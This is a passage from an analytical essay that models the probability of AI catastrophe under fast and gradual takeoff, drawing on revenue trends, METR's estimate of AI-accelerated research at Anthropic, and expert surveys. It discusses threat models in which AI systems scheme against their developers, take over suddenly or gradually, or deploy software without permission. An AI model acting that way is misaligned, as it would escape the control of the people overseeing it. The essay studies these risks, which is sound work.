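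He was fairly pessimistic about the first part. He gave such systems a 40 percent chance of scheming (secretly working against their developers) if nothing was done to prevent it. He put the overall chance of failure at about 70 percent if companies spent their safety budgets as he expected, and at about 25 percent if they spent them ideally. He later called one of the inputs to the 70 percent figure too pessimistic.

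On the second part, he guessed that the aligned systems would succeed if they completed 20 years of research, with more than 100,000 copies working in parallel, before AI became much more capable again. At 40 times human speed, that research would take half a year, and he thought it 65 percent likely that AI would reach that next level sooner. But the systems doing the research would also get faster as they worked, so he calculated that about two and a half weeks could be enough, and he put the chance of success at roughly 80 percent.

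Greenblatt was uncertain about takeoff speed but fixed the amount of research needed at 20 years. Lifland pointed out that this amount is uncertain too and probably varies with the speed of takeoff. If more work on capability yields little because experiments are uninformative or theories don't carry over to new systems, more work on alignment may yield little for the same reasons. Greenblatt mostly agreed and said his analysis had left this out.

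Suppose a fast takeoff leaves time for 10 years' worth of alignment research and a gradual one for 100. Research is equally likely to be productive or unproductive. An optimist thinks alignment needs 5 years' worth of work if research is productive and 50 if it is unproductive. A pessimist thinks it needs 20 or 200. The table gives the chance that researchers finish in time.

| How speed and productivity are related | Optimist, fast | Optimist, gradual | Pessimist, fast | Pessimist, gradual |
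|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Research is unproductive in 3 of 4 gradual takeoffs and 1 of 4 fast ones | 75% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Research is unproductive in every gradual takeoff and no fast one | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If fast and gradual takeoff are equally likely, the optimist's overall chance of success rises from 75 to 100 percent down the table, and the pessimist's falls from 25 percent to 0. This is what Lifland meant when he said that the correlation should push Greenblatt's probability towards an extreme. The correlation also makes takeoff speed matter less. Learning that takeoff is gradual raises both people's chance of success by 25 points in the top row but doesn't change it in the bottom row. Gradual takeoff would be more dangerous than fast takeoff if it left ten times as much time but each year of alignment research achieved less than a tenth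 as much, though nobody in the exchange suggested that the difference is that large.

Greenblatt mentioned a reason for the opposite relation. Intelligence may have a small, simple core that researchers could find largely from first principles. He thinks alignment would be harder in that case, presumably because a single discovery could produce very capable systems before anyone had studied them. Takeoff would probably be fast too. If fast takeoff always came with unproductive alignment research and gradual takeoff with productive research, both people in the example would be certain of failure after a fast takeoff and of success after a gradual one. Evidence against a simple core would then be much more reassuring than evidence that takeoff will be slow for some other reason.

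Lifland's argument also depends on capability and alignment research being alike, which Greenblatt debated separately with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. Greenblatt thinks capability researchers get better feedback, because they can see whether a system performs well, while a system that schemes tries to avoid detection. Shah agrees that capability research has the advantage today, mainly because it can use existing systems while alignment research has to wait for future ones. He expects most of that advantage to disappear once AI can do the research. Many alignment projects also don't need real schemers. For example, researchers can test safeguards on models deliberately trained to be malicious. Shlegeris cautioned that this kind of progress might not reduce the danger from real schemers.

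If Shah is right, slow progress in capability is fairly good evidence that progress in alignment will be slow too. If Greenblatt is right, it is weaker evidence, but alignment research is at a disadvantage at any speed. Either way, the cause of the slowness matters. A shortage of chips may slow capability more than alignment, since one reply to Wentworth suggests that some alignment work needs less computing power. That would give alignment researchers useful extra time. A shortage of good ideas could slow both. So someone who expects a gradual takeoff because chip factories are slow to build has more reason to feel safer than someone who expects it because research is getting harder.

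### A model with three premises

The arguments about time, competition and research difficulty change different premises, so it helps to combine them in one calculation. Suppose the probability of misaligned goals is M = 0.5, the probability of strong competitive pressure is C = 0.6, and the probability of fast takeoff is F = 0.4, with all three independent. The calculation includes three routes to catastrophe.

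- Sudden takeover needs misaligned goals and fast takeoff. If both hold, it succeeds with probability 0.5.
- Gradual takeover needs misaligned goals, competitive pressure and a takeoff that isn't fast. It then succeeds with probability 0.4.
- Loss of influence through competition needs only competitive pressure, and happens with probability 0.1. People hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control even though the systems have the intended goals.

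All these numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. The calculation also assumes that, once the premises hold, one route's success is independent of another's.

If takeoff is fast, sudden takeover has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and loss of influence has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.75 × 0.94 = 0.295.

If takeoff is gradual, both remaining routes need competitive pressure. With that pressure and misaligned goals, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. With the pressure and the intended goals it is 0.1. Each case is equally likely, so the average is 0.28, and multiplying by C gives 0.168. The total is

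0.4 × 0.295 + 0.6 × 0.168 = 0.219

Suppose that evidence lowers F to 0.1 and changes nothing else. The total falls to 0.181. Sudden takeover loses 7.5 points, from 0.10 to 0.025, but gradual takeover gains 3.6 points because its premise about speed has become more likely. Someone who subtracted the loss and forgot the gain would lower the total by about twice as much as they should.

The next table adds changes in M and C, each for one of the reasons discussed above.

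| What the person now believes | M | C | F | Risk if fast | Risk if gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.295 | 0.168 | 0.219 |
| Fast takeoff is less likely | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.168 | 0.181 |
| Also, developers will have time to correct faults | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.146 | 0.157 |
| Or instead, alignment research will yield less | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.342 | 0.190 | 0.205 |
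| Or instead, more developers will compete | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.310 | 0.224 | 0.233 |
| Both time to correct faults and more competition | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.195 | 0.202 |

If the person expects developers to use the extra time well, their total falls by 6 points instead of 4. If they expect more competition, the total ends up higher than it was before they doubted fast takeoff. The total returns to its starting point when C reaches about 0.75, or when M reaches about 0.66.

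Dependence on AI changes a different part of the model by raising the chance that a route leads to catastrophe once its premises hold. If the chance of losing influence under competitive pressure is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and M, C and F are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.228, which is also slightly above the starting point.

These rises come from a change of mind about competition, not from learning about takeoff speed. Someone who already believed that gradual takeoff brings more competition should have used C = 0.8 for gradual takeoff and C = 0.6 for fast takeoff from the beginning. Their total would have started at 0.252 and fallen to 0.231 when they lowered F to 0.1. The same applies to the benefits of time. With M at 0.5 for fast takeoff and 0.4 for gradual takeoff throughout, the total falls from 0.206 to 0.161, which is less than the fall from 0.219 to 0.157 for someone who hadn't considered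 these benefits before.

Evidence against a fast takeoff raises the total risk by itself only if a gradual takeoff is more dangerous than a fast one. With these numbers, even if a gradual takeoff made strong competitive pressure certain, its risk would be 0.28, slightly below the 0.295 for a fast takeoff. But the comparison depends heavily on how often sudden takeover succeeds. If misaligned goals and a fast takeoff led to sudden takeover only 30 percent of the time instead of 50, the risk under a fast takeoff would be 0.201. A gradual takeoff with C at 0.8 would then be more dangerous, at 0.224, and evidence against a fast takeoff would raise the total risk.

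## What the evidence on takeoff speed supports

In the model with three premises, fast takeoff has a single probability, F. But people mean different things by the term, and the evidence of 2025 and 2026 has weakened some of these claims and strengthened others. Four of them often go under the same name:

- *Sudden jump*: at some point, AI capability rises in one step by as much as it would normally rise in several years.
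- *Short passage*: AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it within months, or a year or so at most.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: AI systems that do AI research make progress speed up, even if developers add no more people or chips.
- *Large lead*: one project gets so far ahead that no rival or government can stop its systems.

A sudden takeover requires a fast takeoff, because a slow one would give people years to respond. A jump in capabilities or self-sustaining acceleration could make takeoff fast, but neither is required. A sudden takeover also requires one developer's systems to have a large lead, because rivals with equally strong systems could resist. If systems from several developers acted together, that would be closer to Christiano's influence-seeking systems.

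Many people who expect a fast takeoff don't expect a jump. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, states that "there are no discontinuities in our model", only curves that grow very fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It then takes 1 to 12 months to surpass professionals by a wide margin at practically all cognitive work. Some people had called this a slow takeoff, although the last stage would leave society at most a year to respond. That short last stage matches the earlier definition of fast takeoff, so it is what F should measure.

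### Revenue before takeoff

In 2023 Christiano proposed a way to test the gradual view against the fast one. On the gradual view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will earn less, and the figure could be anywhere from 10 million dollars a year, if ten people in a basement make the breakthrough, to nearly 10 trillion.

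Suppose the fast view spreads its probability evenly over the six. Once AI earns 1 billion dollars a year and takeoff hasn't happened, two of the six have passed. The fast view gave this a probability of only 2/3, while the gradual view implied it would happen, so the evidence favours the gradual view by 3/2. At 100 billion, four of the six have passed and the factor is 3. (This includes the earlier 3/2, so someone who had already made that update would now multiply by only 2.)

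Christiano guessed that revenue would be about 1 billion dollars in 2023 and 10 billion two or three years later, but it grew faster. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that the company's annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a full year) had passed 20 billion in 2025. The largest figures for 2026 are unconfirmed. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion by the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's was near 70 billion, which would put the two companies together above 100 billion. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the annualised revenue of a single product, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, at over 2.5 billion, which is more than Christiano's figure for 2023.

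The table applies the calculation to the three-premise model, starting from F = 0.4 and a total of 0.219, and changes nothing else.

| AI's yearly revenue | Status | Factor for the gradual view | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Passed | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.207 |
| $20 billion | Passed, according to OpenAI | 2.2 | 0.23 | 0.197 |
| $100 billion | Passed, if the press reports are right | 3 | 0.18 | 0.191 |
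| $1 trillion | Not reached | 6 | 0.10 | 0.181 |

If the press reports are right, F falls from 0.4 to 0.18, but the total probability of catastrophe falls by less than three percentage points. Someone who chose 0.4 in late 2026 with these revenues in mind has already accounted for them, so lowering F because of them would count them twice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who leans towards a fast takeoff, replied that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he never made. Byrnes expects takeoff to come from a different kind of AI, one that can keep working out new things without drifting into error, so his view has no implications for how much language models will earn. He also thought nobody could reasonably have doubted that language models would earn their first billion dollars, since the translation industry alone is supposedly worth 60 billion dollars a year and tourists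 were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s.

Christiano answered that if ordinary AI transforms the world before Byrnes's kind arrives, that is a gradual takeoff. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect ordinary AI to level off before it transforms the world, or expect the breakthrough so soon that ordinary AI has no time to grow. Byrnes could place the ceiling between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and then ordinary AI reaching $100 billion would not be evidence against him. But Christiano asked why ordinary AI could reach $1 trillion and not $10 trillion.

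Christiano seems right that the fast view implies a ceiling, and Byrnes seems right that it doesn't imply an even spread of probability below that ceiling. The factor of 3 comes from assuming an even spread. Someone who would have given a 90 percent chance that ordinary AI reaches 100 billion before a fast takeoff should lower F only from 0.4 to 0.375, which lowers the total to 0.216.

Revenue also can't count in favour of a fast takeoff, so any evidence for one has to come from elsewhere. Until takeoff happens, each increase in revenue either supports the gradual view or leaves the odds unchanged. Christiano accepted this as a feature of the two hypotheses.

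The calculation mainly counts against a sudden jump from AI that hardly matters to AI that dominates. In Davidson's model, AI can do a fifth of all jobs years before the final stage, so high revenue is expected even though the final stage is short. Christiano's own views show that high early revenue and a short final stage are compatible. According to thezvi's November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause.

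### Whether capability has jumped

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its September 2026 data, the best score had risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year over the previous two years. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. This progress has been very fast, but it has come in many steps.

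Time horizons are a poor guide to future AI progress. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Real work may also differ from test tasks, which leave out messy work because a computer has to be able to mark the answers right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than the charts suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.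 Naam's data suggest that people who extrapolate the charts will expect human-level AI too early, but they don't show that progress has stopped, and they include little from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

The best candidate for a recent jump is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models are consistent with a single jump in capability at Mythos and growth at the old rate otherwise. The company's unreleased models are not, because their scores keep pulling away from the old trend. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Progress inside the company therefore looks like a series of quick steps.

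Even if AI progress is smooth inside a company, people outside it could still experience a jump. If the company uses several generations of a model internally and releases only the last, or if that model acts on its own, the public sees all the progress at once, without the warning that the earlier generations gave people inside the company.

Revenue and these scores have both weakened the case for a sudden jump. They don't refute it, because a new type of AI like the one Byrnes describes might not show up in the trends beforehand. The trends count against his view only to the extent that language models keep succeeding at work he expected them to fail at.

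### How much AI speeds up its own development

Chan and colleagues collect figures from Anthropic on how much of its research AI does. AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. AI can also do a large share of the work without greatly speeding up progress, and in September Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

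The most direct evidence so far came two months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

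METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express article reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025.

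The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says that lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

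Some well-informed people hadn't expected a speed-up of this size. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4 percent. But if the true overall speed-up is 1.3 times and AI accounts for 80 percent of it, AI's contribution is about 1.2 times, which is within the range Greenblatt predicted. METR's range includes that possibility, so the report is strong evidence that AI speeds up research and weaker evidence that the speed-up is much larger than experts expected.

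Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But the company's models improved only about twice as fast. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also has to wait for experiments and training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He added that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

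### When the speed-up would sustain itself

A tool that makes every researcher twice as fast raises the pace of progress once and leaves it there. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to lead to a bigger one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen if developers added no more researchers or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

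return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. (For this purpose they define capability so that one more ECI point multiplies it by about 2.7.)

- The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become for each percent of extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because they estimate that both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year.
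- Capability per unit of efficiency is about 6.5. If algorithms need 1 percent less computing power for the same result, the ECI score rises by about 0.065 points.
- Research effort per unit of capability is the quantity for which they have almost no direct evidence.

The third therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Suppose a model scores one ECI point higher than the last and increases research effort by 15 percent. The extra effort makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, which raises the next model's score by about one point, so each round adds about as much as the one before. The gains grow from round to round if the increase in effort is above 15 percent and shrink if it is below.

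To see how close Anthropic is to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies had found no clear benefit to engineers at the start of that period, but by April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported being 4 times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineers' labour is only part of research, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself over this period. But the 9 percent is an average, and the latest points probably added more than the early ones.

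The threshold also depends on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of a closely related quantity, r, for three subfields of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. A return of 1.2 would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 13 percent, and a return of 1.9 would lower it to about 8 percent, which is below the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. The conclusion that the threshold hasn't been reached therefore depends on a return of less than about 1.7.

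METR's later figures suggest a stronger loop. If employees really became twice as productive when they moved from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model, and the new model scored no more than about five points higher, that would meet the 15 percent threshold. This doesn't allow for exaggeration or for the parts of research that need computing power instead of labour, so the real figure could be well below the threshold.

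Even a self-sustaining loop may not last. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. However much AI improves that process, the computing power needed for training can fall by at most half, so progress speeds up and then slows. The speed-up may also be limited to programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, and not extend to work that takes judgement or slow experiments in the physical world. This could reconcile METR's results, which concern well-specified tasks, with Naam's, which concern messy ones. A narrow speed-up wouldn't rule out a sudden takeover, since Sotala's scenarios include an AI that lacks general superintelligence but excels at cyberwarfare.

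METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list several bottlenecks that could still appear, including computing power, data and politics. At least 20 American data centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Self-sustaining acceleration has gained the most support of the four claims. In 2024 it was mostly a theoretical possibility, but there are now measurements of AI speeding up AI research, including one by an outside group. These measurements don't yet show that the acceleration can sustain itself. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the recent speed-up may therefore come from developers devoting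 more compute to it, which doesn't count as self-sustaining.

### How short the passage could be

No AI does everything a human researcher does, so nobody has observed how long the next step would take. Chan and colleagues calculate it from past research. Chan's 21 co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They ask what happens once AI does all AI research, so that better software means more or better researchers, who then write better software.

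Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. On average, the estimates for the three subfields imply that each doubling of software quality takes only 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the present pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

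This calculation leaves out any sudden gain from automation, although a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. It also leaves out limits on data and computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more. The estimates of r are very uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the 90 percent intervals extend well below 1. If r is 1.2 instead of the average of about 1.4, the same calculation gives a tenfold pace after about 31 months instead of 17, and if r is exactly 1, the pace never increases.

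Estimates of r from past data may also be too high, because researchers had ever more computing power and some of their ideas pay off only at large scale. But the estimates mostly leave out progress outside the first stage of training, which would make them too low. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold for one. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for the threshold, so the two papers aren't independent evidence on this point.

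Lifland and Halstead's group now expects an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028, which would put the two milestones only months apart. But the group has often revised its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published eleven months earlier, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. METR's report was the biggest reason for the latest change, so if METR's estimate is too high, much of the group's confidence is unjustified. Thezvi, who finds the situation grim, still puts the chance of an AI that could replace human researchers arriving in 2027 below 50 percent.

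The claim that takeoff will be fast has gained moderate support. The evidence is indirect, but the most plausible mechanism for a fast takeoff looks stronger than it did a year ago. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does little to weaken the claim, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately.

### Whether one project could pull far ahead

The evidence is thin, but several companies seem to be speeding up together. *2027*, an unofficial newsletter by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). It also reports that OpenAI rated its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement. The newest model is not clearly the best, though. In *AI #197*, Thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier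 model but prefers Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

But rivals that are close today may not stay close. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download lag the best closed ones by four months. That gap is modest at the present pace, but if progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace. A company that starts to accelerate even slightly earlier than its rivals could widen the gap further, especially if it keeps its best models to itself.

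Other forces would narrow the gap between AI developers. Lifland and Halstead's group thinks China could probably steal the recipe for an AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Governments could also intervene, or companies could agree to slow down. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it has information its competitors would want, but any company might say the same of its research methods.

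The evidence has not clearly strengthened or weakened the claim of a large lead. A large lead is more plausible if takeoff is fast, because a lag of the same number of months then means a larger gap in capability.

### What happens to F

Applying Christiano's factor of 3 to F treats all short passages as if they came from a jump. Suppose that half of the original 0.4 comes from a jump and half from smooth acceleration. Revenue of 100 billion dollars then makes the jump a third as probable relative to the other possibilities, but it isn't evidence about whether smooth acceleration will lead to a short passage. The measurements of AI research are evidence that it will. The table covers two cases, in which these measurements are two or four times as probable if acceleration will lead to a short passage as they are otherwise. The ratios of two and four and the even split are invented.

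| Evidence counted | Short passage by a jump | Short passage by acceleration | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.219 |
| Revenue | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.207 |
| Revenue and research speed-up (ratio 2) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.224 |
| Revenue and research speed-up (ratio 4) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.243 |

With a ratio of about 1.7, the two kinds of evidence cancel out and F stays at 0.4. A ratio that low is easy to defend, because AI would also speed up research in many futures where the gains later hit a bottleneck. But someone who updates only on revenue, which is evidence against the jump, and concludes that the probability of fast takeoff has fallen to 18 percent has ignored the evidence for the other route to fast takeoff.

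The lead affects a different part of the model, the 50 percent chance that sudden takeover succeeds once AI systems have misaligned goals and takeoff is fast. If close competition lowers that chance to 30 percent, the total in the row with a ratio of 2 falls from 0.224 to 0.182. This change is larger than the one from revenue, and it concerns the claim that people have measured least.

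## Where the probabilities and the correlations come from

Most of the numbers in the worked examples are invented. Replacing them requires either the share of catastrophes that would come by sudden takeover or two estimates of total risk, one for a fast takeoff and one for a gradual takeoff. It also requires knowing how the routes are related. Researchers have asked experts about the shares and have come fairly close to asking about the two risks, but they have learned very little about how the routes are related.

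### Shares from a 2020 survey

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. They told respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and asked how probable each of these scenarios would then be:

- "Superintelligence": sudden takeover by a single AI system, as in Bostrom's book.
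- Influence-seeking systems, from the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- Easy-to-measure goals, from Christiano's first part.
- War: people fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.
- Other scenarios.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other". The respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so their answers are a poor guide to what experts think now.

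Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5 to 20 percent, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

Under the limit given earlier, closing a route with a 12.5 percent share lowers the total by at most an eighth, provided the other routes stay as likely as before. Someone at 30 percent would end up at 26.25 percent or higher. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the unpublished full paper, reports that the median respondent put the total risk at about 10 percent, an eighth of which is 1.25 percentage points. But a respondent who gave "Superintelligence" a 70 percent share could cut their total by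 up to 70 percent without inconsistency, so the limit depends heavily on whose share is used.

No one person could consistently hold all the median estimates, because they add up to at most 82.5 percent rather than 100. Using the mean for "Superintelligence", which was 16 percent, would raise the limit to about a sixth.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also warned that the scenarios may overlap. For example, a country might start a war because it expects a rival's AI to take off within weeks. If respondents counted this under "war", evidence against fast takeoff would also make some catastrophes outside the "Superintelligence" share less likely, and the total could fall by more than an eighth. Some respondents also described variations on "Superintelligence" under "other". If every catastrophe under "other" needed a fast takeoff too, the share that depends on one would be 32.5 percent, and the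 total could fall by up to nearly a third.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a way to express this kind of uncertainty. If one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends methods that keep the lower and upper bounds separate, calling them belief and plausibility. Applying this to the survey's medians puts fast takeoff's share between 12.5 and 32.5 percent, if the other four scenarios never need fast takeoff. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 30 percent should then keep at least 20 to 26 percent after ruling out fast takeoff, depending on how much of "other" they attribute to it.

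These limits don't determine how much the total probability falls, because a route's share doesn't measure how often another route would have caused the same catastrophe later.

The survey also asked how respondents' views had changed since their first year in the field, and 69 percent had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that respondents may have done so because they had come to expect other scenarios to happen first, rather than because they had lost faith in fast takeoff. Suppose someone expects sudden takeover in 10 futures out of 100, and then decides that a war would destroy civilisation earlier in 4 of them. Sudden takeover now causes only 6 catastrophes, but its premises are as probable as before and the total number of catastrophes hasn't fallen.

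### Risk with and without a sudden advance

The nearest thing to estimates of d(fast) and d(gradual) comes from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), to read, argue and make forecasts for eight weeks. Over that time, the median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent in the worried group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

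Participants estimated the probability of each of 33 events that might happen by 2030, and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the risk if the event didn't happen, since the two risks, weighted by the chances that the event does and doesn't happen, must average to the person's overall estimate. The same calculation works for takeoff speed. If someone puts the overall risk at 30 percent, thinks fast and gradual takeoff are equally likely, and would put the risk at 45 percent if they knew takeoff would be fast, then they must put it at 15 percent if takeoff is gradual.

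The table gives the worried group's medians for some of the events. Each median can come from a different person, so the rows don't average exactly to 25 percent.

| Event by 2030 | Probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computing power needed for a record result in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% | 23% |
| An AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it, without anyone asking or allowing it to | 10% | 30% | 21% |
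| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Experts agree that a theoretical solution to the alignment problem should work | 5% | 2% | 24% |

The first event is the closest to a fast takeoff, and both groups regarded it as a sign that AI could improve itself. If it doesn't happen, the worried group's median falls only from 25 to 23 percent, as one would expect from people who think there are other routes to catastrophe. A solution to the alignment problem would bring the median down to 2 percent, because most of the routes they worry about need misaligned goals. The sceptics gave the 100-fold improvement a 2 percent chance. If it happened, their estimate would triple, but only to 0.3 percent.

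These figures are still a poor substitute for d(fast) and d(gradual). Even if the first event doesn't happen by 2030, it could happen in 2033, and takeoff could be fast without such an abrupt improvement. The second event involves an AI deploying software without permission, which would be a sign of misaligned goals as well as evidence about speed. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe. Their estimates therefore leave out part of what the slower routes threaten, because people could survive in large numbers but permanently lose control of their future.

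Participants also considered how their estimates of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimate, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. Some took explosive growth as a sign that dangerous AI was coming, while others took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI well enough to use it. One worried participant reasoned that such growth would probably mean that superhuman AI had already existed for up to a year without killing everyone. An estimate of risk "given explosive growth" can therefore be lower than d(fast), the risk at the moment a fast takeoff begins, because it can take into account that people survived the growth.

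Settling one question rarely brought people's estimates much closer together. The most useful question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2, mostly because the worried participant would lower their estimate if no such organisation found these abilities.

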